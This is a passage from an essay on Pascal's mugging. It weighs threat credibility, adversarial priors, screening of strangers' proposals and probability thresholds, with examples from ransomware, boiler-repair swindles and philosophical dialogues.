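A victim can test the decryption key within hours. If it doesn't work, she will tell the company negotiating on her behalf, and the gang's next victims will be less willing to pay. She can't test the promise to delete the stolen data, because the gang could keep a copy for years without anyone knowing. It can therefore break this promise at little risk to its reputation.

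In late 2020, Coveware, the negotiating company cited earlier, warned that several gangs had published data after receiving a ransom or had come back to demand another. When British police and their partners took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American school software company, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the criminals deleting the data. In May 2025, someone used data from the same theft to demand money from individual school districts.

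These cases don't show how often gangs break their word, because victims learn about a retained copy only if someone uses it or the police seize it. The known cases are therefore a minimum, but they still make the promise worth less. If the stolen data would be published 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 60 per cent of the time after a payment, a victim who would lose $1 million from publication should offer no more than $300,000 for the promise.

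### From common threats to unheard-of ones

People who exposed the fakes in these cases mostly relied on facts rather than judgements of character. They rang the daughter, compared Bitcoin addresses, or knew that the police don't collect fines by telephone. Frightening details and a convincing voice were useless or misleading as evidence, because the fraudsters had worked hardest on them. Investigators did consider motives, but inferred them from practical arrangements, as the earlier questions about a threatener's incentives suggest. For example, a sender who doesn't try to find out who has paid probably doesn't intend to treat those people differently.

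Pascal's mugger would be much harder to expose. He is standing in front of his target, so he can see whether she has paid. She can ask him to prove his powers, but if he fails, that only lowers the odds that his threat is real, and she cannot phone anyone to check whether 3^^^^3 people are safe.

That leaves the base rate, but the record of common threats can't show that it is low enough. Even if someone had investigated all 4.3 million sextortion emails in the 2019 study and found that every one was a bluff, the true rate of genuine threats could still be as high as one in 1.4 million, at the same 95 per cent confidence level as before. If the same rate applied to the mugger, refusing him five dollars would be justified as long as the harm he threatened was worth less than about $7 million. Each further million harmless emails would raise that limit by less than $2 million.

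We also have no good reason to think the same rate applies. In an editorial for MELANI's 2016 report, Martin Sibler of the reinsurance company Swiss Re contrasts cyberattacks with hurricanes. Insurers can learn from old hurricanes because new ones behave in much the same way, but attackers change their methods, so twenty years of records are only of limited use. If records of attacks on websites are of limited use even for predicting the next decade's attacks, we can learn very little about a being from outside the Matrix from records of people who send millions of emails in the hope of a few hundred dollars.

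No useful record could ever exist of how often threats to kill everyone are carried out. People can count how many threats to break windows or steal data came true, but if anyone had carried out a threat to kill everyone, nobody would be left to count it. Survivors will therefore always find that no such threat has been carried out.

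## Priors that treat adversaries and natural hazards differently

No record can be used to estimate the probability of the mugger's threat, so the target must rely on her prior. Solomonoff's prior ranks hypotheses by the length of their descriptions, regardless of who raised them. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a short and openly tentative post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a prior that would take the source into account. Most people can tell a swindle from a stroke of luck fairly well, and they usually err on the side of caution. The post suggests first developing a general method for detecting adversaries, then applying it to Pascal's mugging.

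### Three requirements

The post gives no formula, but it lists three properties that such a prior would probably have. When nobody is trying to exploit the agent, the prior should give the same probabilities as Solomonoff's, which the post calls the universal prior. It should severely penalise attacks by less intelligent adversaries, with a larger penalty for a wider gap in intelligence. An attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary should be indistinguishable from ordinary evidence. An agent with this prior would give nothing to a stupid mugger but would hand its money to a brilliant one without realising what had happened.

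Nobody would want the third property for its own sake. It concedes that any method of detection can be outwitted, which is surely true.

The second property is harder to defend. A liar who is less intelligent than his target is easier to catch, but he can throw a brick just as well. The shopkeeper should believe a threat less because it is clumsy only if fake threats are clumsy more often than genuine ones. That is plausible for Pascal's mugger, since a being who could simulate a universe would probably have a better way to get five dollars, but much less plausible for someone who threatens to break a window.

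Together, the requirements also fail where the stakes are highest. A being with powers from outside the Matrix would presumably be far more intelligent than his target. Under the third property, the target would treat his threat like evidence from nature and go back to Solomonoff's prior. If she thinks there is any chance that he is what he claims to be, she faces the same enormous number as before.

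### What the universal prior already contains

One reader of the post replied that Solomonoff's prior works well against adversaries because some of its programs describe worlds with honest muggers and others describe worlds with liars of every kind. But nobody can compute the prior, so it is equally useless for dealing with muggers and with the weather. Someone with a "hypercomputer", an imaginary machine that can compute what ordinary computers can't, could use it. Another reader added that this person would also need to know that nothing else in their universe had such a machine.

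*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reaches a similar conclusion about the share of muggers who keep their promises. If a mugger could be running any program, calculating this share amounts to finding the probability that a random program halts. This number, called Chaitin's constant, is uncomputable. The argument rules out an exact answer, but some estimates can still be better than others, just as an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire without computing its exact probability.

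Containing adversaries may even be a fault in a prior. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that Solomonoff's prior is "malign" because some of its programs describe worlds whose inhabitants might work out that someone is using the prior and try to influence its predictions, without ever contacting the user. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes its author's original objection that if correct reasoning leads us to conclude that we may live in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should believe it, and it is no more an attack than any other unwelcome conclusion. The author later came to agree partly with Christiano.

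In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy considers giving an AI an "atheist prior" that would exclude the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation, though she thinks this might be very difficult in practice. An AI with this prior would reject the claims of Pascal's mugger regardless of his intent, so it would disbelieve an honest visitor from outside the simulation as firmly as a liar. Kosoy also says that people who study possible simulators would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from them. This commitment is a policy and doesn't require a special prior.

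### Intent in the prior and intent in the evidence

"Prior" can mean a probability or, more loosely, a habit of caution, and the two need different justifications. An ideal Bayesian, who considers every relevant hypothesis and updates on evidence without error, would need no special prior for adversaries. She would have hypotheses about what people want and what the world is like, and would update both when somebody threatened her.

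Suppose 10 of the 10,000 boilers in a town have a dangerous fault. A householder's pressure gauge might alert her by going into the red, which happens with nine out of ten faulty boilers and one in 200 sound ones. Or she might get a letter telling her to send £60 for a new valve. Honest engineers have found 5 of the faulty boilers and written to their owners, and swindlers have sent an identical letter to 100 homes at random.

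Her prior probability of a fault is one in 1,000. A red gauge raises it to about 15 per cent, because 9 faulty boilers and about 50 sound ones have red gauges. A letter raises it to only about 5 per cent, because about 5 of the 105 letters sent went to homes with faulty boilers. She starts from the same prior in both cases, and can account for the swindlers' intentions when she works out how much a letter should raise it.

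A householder who suspects that swindlers write about faulty boilers could instead build that suspicion into her prior for faults. Lopez-Wild explains in *Testing for Priors* that, for subjective Bayesians, rationality requires only that a person's beliefs be coherent. They would therefore have no objection, but they would also have no reason to recommend her prior to anyone else. Schwarz suggests a stricter standard, under which rational priors lead to true beliefs in the agent's actual circumstances and would also do so if those circumstances had been different. A householder who thought faults less likely because swindlers write about them would fail this test. She would take even a red gauge less seriously, although no swindler had touched it.

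### When the probabilities depend on the policy

The contributor who remarked that people who pay muggers will face fake ones also concluded, more generally, that what an agent encounters depends on her strategy, partly because other people adapt to it. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, describes an observer who can't act on the world. The contributor thought a better theory might neutralise the argument from enormous numbers, but offered this only as a hint about where to look.

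The boiler example shows what such a theory would have to include. If the householders are known to buy valves, the swindlers might send 1,000 letters instead of 100. About 6 of the 1,005 letters would then go to homes with faulty boilers, and only the 5 from engineers would lead to a valve that worked, so paying would prevent an explosion about 0.5 per cent of the time. If an explosion would cost £10,000, paying is worth about £50, less than the £60 price and down from about £476 when the swindlers sent only 100 letters. By contrast, the chance of a fault when the gauge is red stays at 15 per cent however many valves people buy.

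Willingness to pay can lead people to send more threatening letters, but it can't make gauges turn red more often, even though both concern the same boiler. The falling and rolled boulders differed in the same way.

The householder doesn't need a new prior each time she changes her policy. She can hold a fixed set of beliefs about swindlers and apply it to her own town. Those beliefs can include that swindlers write more letters where letters work. Making the probabilities depend directly on her choice would repeat the mistake in the termite example, since refusing to buy a valve can't make her boiler safer.

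### Screening by people who can't calculate everything

Real people can't consider every hypothesis, and thinking takes time. Suppose the householder gets 100 unusual proposals from strangers in a year. Two are honest and would each bring her £500, while the other 98 are frauds and would each cost her £50. If she accepted them all, she would lose £3,900. If she spent £20 worth of time on each and judged nine in ten correctly, she would lose £1,590, because she would gain £900 from the honest proposals but lose £490 to the frauds and spend £2,000 worth of time. Throwing them all away unread is the best of the three options because she would lose nothing.

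She can throw proposals away as a screening step before she assigns a probability to anything. One contributor to the discussion that led to the post compared this to what computer security specialists call limiting the attack surface, which means reducing the number of ways an outsider can interfere with a system. People who expect others to be friendly can be open to strange proposals, while those who expect hostility can restrict themselves to simple dealings that are easy to check, though they will miss some good opportunities.

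Screening also protects people from their own mistakes. Suppose someone estimates the probabilities of 10,000 remote dangers. Each has a true probability of one in a billion, and she is right about all of them except one, which she puts at one in a million. If chance determines which danger comes to her attention, her estimate will on average be only about 10 per cent too high. But a swindler who discovers her mistake will bring up that danger every time, and her estimate will be 1,000 times too high.

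A stranger can search for her mistakes in a way that a storm can't, so she has good reason to treat his story differently, even if her beliefs about swindlers are perfectly accurate. He chose to tell her about this danger out of all the dangers he could have mentioned, and that choice is evidence about how far she should trust her own estimate of it. An ideal Bayesian makes no such mistakes and would not need this protection.

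### How screening fails

A swindler who knows how his target screens requests can design his approach to pass. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny instead of $20 and mentions that he will ask another 1,999 times. A target who rejects any request for more than a dollar would still pay him the full $20. If she refuses to deal with strangers, he can spend a few weeks getting to know her first.

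The screen may also exclude honest people. If each of the two honest proposals were worth £5,000, the householder would forgo a gain of £6,510 a year by throwing the letters away instead of examining them all. She may never find out, because she doesn't read them. A bank's fraud department has the same problem when it rings a customer whose account really is under attack, because the customer may have learned to hang up on such calls. The customer can protect herself without ignoring the warning by hanging up and ringing the number on her bank card.

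Another contributor joked that nobody can exploit the trading strategy of a rock with "no deal" written on it. That is true only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a company writes that it will renew a subscription for £20 unless the customer replies. A customer who throws away every unexpected letter will pay the £20. The company can exploit her refusal to engage because it chooses what happens if she doesn't respond.

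A speaker can also present a threat as a warning about something they do not control. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. He says the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines and has almost finished one for this disease, but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The stranger has left his wallet at home, so he asks the descendant to buy him a pint so that the brewery can pay the bill.

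Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the rest of the story is true. The chance that his £2 will save humanity is therefore one in a quadrillion. The stranger has shown him estimates that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future, so buying the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early for some other reason, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. At the stranger's figure of 20,000 days to a life, that is still 2,000 days (the dialogue says 200, apparently a slip), so Pascal buys the pint.

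A screen only for threats would let this story through, because the stranger doesn't threaten anyone. But Pascal could remove the stranger's motive by buying another pint and drinking it himself, an option neither of them mentions. The brewery would still get its £2 and the stranger would get nothing, so people who want free beer would have no reason to tell him such stories, though brewers still might. Pascal would still be spending £2 on one chance in a quadrillion, and the stranger's motive doesn't affect whether that is sensible.

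### The hurricane

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a person who tries to avoid muggings by treating every probability of 1/20 or less as zero. A friend offers him a bet on a 20-sided die in which he wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses a fortune on 20. He accepts, since his rule treats the chance of losing as zero. If they keep playing, he is more likely than not to be ruined within 14 rolls.

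In the discussion that led to the post, the person who raised the question objected that a sensible person would refuse to play for such a sum at any odds. Most people who suspect they are dealing with a clever adversary walk away.

One respondent replaced the die with a hurricane. Suppose one strikes every 20 years on average and would destroy the man's house. If the house is worth £200,000, he should expect to lose £10,000 a year, so insurance at £4,000 a year would be a bargain. Because he treats 1/20 as zero, he doesn't buy it. This time he can't walk away, since going without insurance is itself a bet that there will be no hurricane. The same is true of asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, which people are exposed to whether or not they choose to think about them. The respondent considered the talk of adversaries a distraction, because it addressed a different and easier problem and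 let people claim to have dealt with Pascal's mugging when they had not.

Another contributor answered that a hurricane isn't trying to trick the homeowner into a bad decision, so he should estimate the odds in the ordinary way and buy the insurance. But if people learn how he makes decisions and then offer him strange bets, he may reasonably suspect that they have found a flaw in his reasoning. People do have such flaws, yet most never lose all their money to swindlers, and the contributor thought it worth asking how they avoid it.

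The objection succeeds against anyone who offers suspicion of strangers as a solution to the whole problem. It doesn't show that exploitation is trivial, and the sums people lose to impostors suggest it isn't. A probability of 1/20 is also too large to raise the original difficulty, since almost everyone agrees that the man should buy insurance. An asteroid with a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth is a better test. If it would kill eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. That would easily justify paying astronomers to measure its orbit more precisely, and few people would regard that as a mugging.

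The difficulty returns if the stakes grow faster than the probability falls. One of Yudkowsky's readers called the version without a mugger the scariest. Like de Blanc's result, that version needs only the hypotheses that Solomonoff's prior already includes. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the core of the problem.

Motives can still matter when the danger is natural, because people usually hear about such dangers from other people. A man selling hurricane insurance may earn a commission, so a homeowner should allow for that interest when the salesman tells him that hurricanes strike every 20 years. If the homeowner checks the weather records and they confirm this, the salesman's motives no longer matter.

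### Muggings without a mugger

Balfour's dialogue continues after Pascal has bought the pint. The stranger warns him that he will be mugged at every waking moment for the rest of his life, though not by anyone in particular, because any action might slightly raise or lower the chance of human extinction. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, these slight differences will nearly always outweigh his ordinary reasons for choosing one action over another.

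The stranger's example is a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one passes an important diplomatic building, and if Pascal takes it, he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a treaty that would reduce the risk of nuclear war. So he should use the other shop.

Pascal replies that the shop near the diplomats has pale blue packaging, while the other uses bright orange, which might make people irritable. His purchases help the blue shop stay in business, so some future leader may shop there and be a little less likely to make a rash decision. He concludes that the risks are impossible to compare, so he might as well treat them as equal. The stranger answers, as critics of the many muggers argument do, that the risks are unlikely to be exactly equal.

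Nobody in this part of the story wants anything from Pascal, so he can't ask what the envoy would gain by lying, or whether his choice of shop will encourage others to exploit him. Neither a reputation for refusing threats nor any penalty for adversaries will help him.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Pascal ends up in this position because of a view philosophers call fanaticism. Kosonen (2025), in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, defines it as the claim that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some larger benefit at that probability would be better than the certain one. One argument for it, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, features a devil who always keeps his word. He offers someone with one year to live ten happy years with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Next he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999 squared. Each offer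 multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years.

Since the devil is honest, suspicion can't explain where the person went wrong. She could have stopped early, with ten billion years and a probability above 0.99. But to say that she should have stopped, one has to say that at some point a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the reward, however large. (The alternative is to deny that if each offer is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.)

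The simplest way to stop the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, gives one in a trillion as an example. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, which surveys proposed thresholds and discusses game theory only in a footnote, reports that Christian Tarsney has suggested about one in a billion for practical purposes. Tarsney starts from the fact that people don't know how much good or bad the world will contain regardless of what they do. Given this uncertainty, a tiny chance of an enormous gain may not be enough to make an option clearly better. His argument permits people to ignore such chances but doesn't require it.

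A threshold of one in a billion gives sensible answers in the cases above. Pascal may ignore the pint, which has a probability of one in a quadrillion, but not the asteroid, which has a probability of one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million, so it would be odd to set the threshold that high.

But the size of a probability depends on how one describes the risk. If a house has one chance in 300 of burning down this year, it has about one chance in 9.5 billion of catching fire in any given second. An owner who considered each second separately and ignored risks that small would never buy a smoke alarm. *Against the de minimis principle*, by Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson, objects to setting a threshold below which risks are *de minimis*, or small enough to ignore. It argues that a threshold will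 either recommend ignoring things that matter, such as the certain death of a person, or be unusable by people with ordinary abilities and information. For example, if a factory is certain to fatally poison exactly one of a country's 50 million inhabitants, each of them faces a risk of one in 50 million, which many people would ignore. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Rethink Priorities, also lists the objection that a threshold gives no guidance when every relevant probability falls below it.

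Other proposals limit how much a person should bet. A commenter on *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* recommends the Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over repeated bets. Someone following it never stakes a larger share of their wealth than their probability of winning, so they would give little to a mugger who promised riches. Another commenter noticed that threats are different, because the formula treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Someone following it would give up 90 per cent of their fortune to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing all of it, whether the danger came from a mugger or a meteorite.

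### Outlandish, abnormal or merely unlikely

Some philosophers think we shouldn't sort risks by probability at all. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, bases the threshold for ignoring a risk on how abnormal it would be for the event to happen. Critics of this approach include Lundgren and Stefánsson. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, responds to the objection that ignored risks add up, but claims only that reinterpreting the theory can avoid this problem to an extent.

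Kaczmarek's unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers. In the first, a shifty man offers to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension in return for some pocket change. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She offers to release it for the same pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value. He would reject the first but accept the second, and he thinks many people would agree.

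He explains that snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our best understanding of the world, while we would have to abandon that understanding if the spell worked. He proposes that people are allowed to ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could happen only if a theory they hardly believe were true. They can then dismiss the magic without ignoring every improbable event. But where physicists seriously disagree, nobody is allowed to dismiss a danger just because one of the rival theories rules it out.

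This distinction doesn't depend on intent, since the warlord is at least as wicked as the man with the spell. The rule would also dismiss Yudkowsky's mugger, whatever his motives, and any equally bizarre natural hazard. Kaczmarek expects every mugger to make fantastic threats eventually, because there is a limit to what one person can realistically do. But the stranger in Balfour's pub seems to stay within that limit. Secret laboratories, vaccines and unpaid electricity bills are all compatible with what we know about the world, so Pascal would need another reason to keep his £2.

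Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents, returns to a probability threshold but ties it to the agent's own reliability. The agent should ignore any hypothesis that is less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning. The chance of such a failure might be one in ten billion or less for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that a malfunction would better explain any evidence for a hypothesis below this threshold, but that isn't true in general. Someone who reads a 12-digit lottery result should believe it, for the same reason as with the tickets in Laplace's urn.

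Razdan also wants the agent to keep a prior for malicious offers, update it with experience and adjust the threshold where deception is common. This comes close to the adversarial prior requested in the LessWrong post. Applying the adjusted threshold to everything would be dangerous, because an agent surrounded by swindlers would start to neglect fires and floods. Razdan considers a similar objection about nuclear meltdowns and replies that most catastrophic risks are far above the threshold, and that specialists can assess the rest separately with their own thresholds.

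None of these proposals is generally accepted. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that the better versions of the moderate view survive the main objections, and that fanatics face many of the same problems. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive and explains that fanatics, too, can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, even when the person trading with them doesn't lie.

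A solution would still leave the target open to ordinary deception. Kaczmarek acknowledges that his warlord could throw the medicine into the sea whether or not it snows. Suppose the chance of snow is one in 100,000 and the medicine would save two million children. If the warlord is certain to keep her word, the pocket change saves an expected 20 lives. If she keeps it one time in ten, it saves an expected two, still an excellent result for pocket change. But if accepting her offer encourages ten other warlords to seize medicine, accepting may lead to far more deaths than it prevents.
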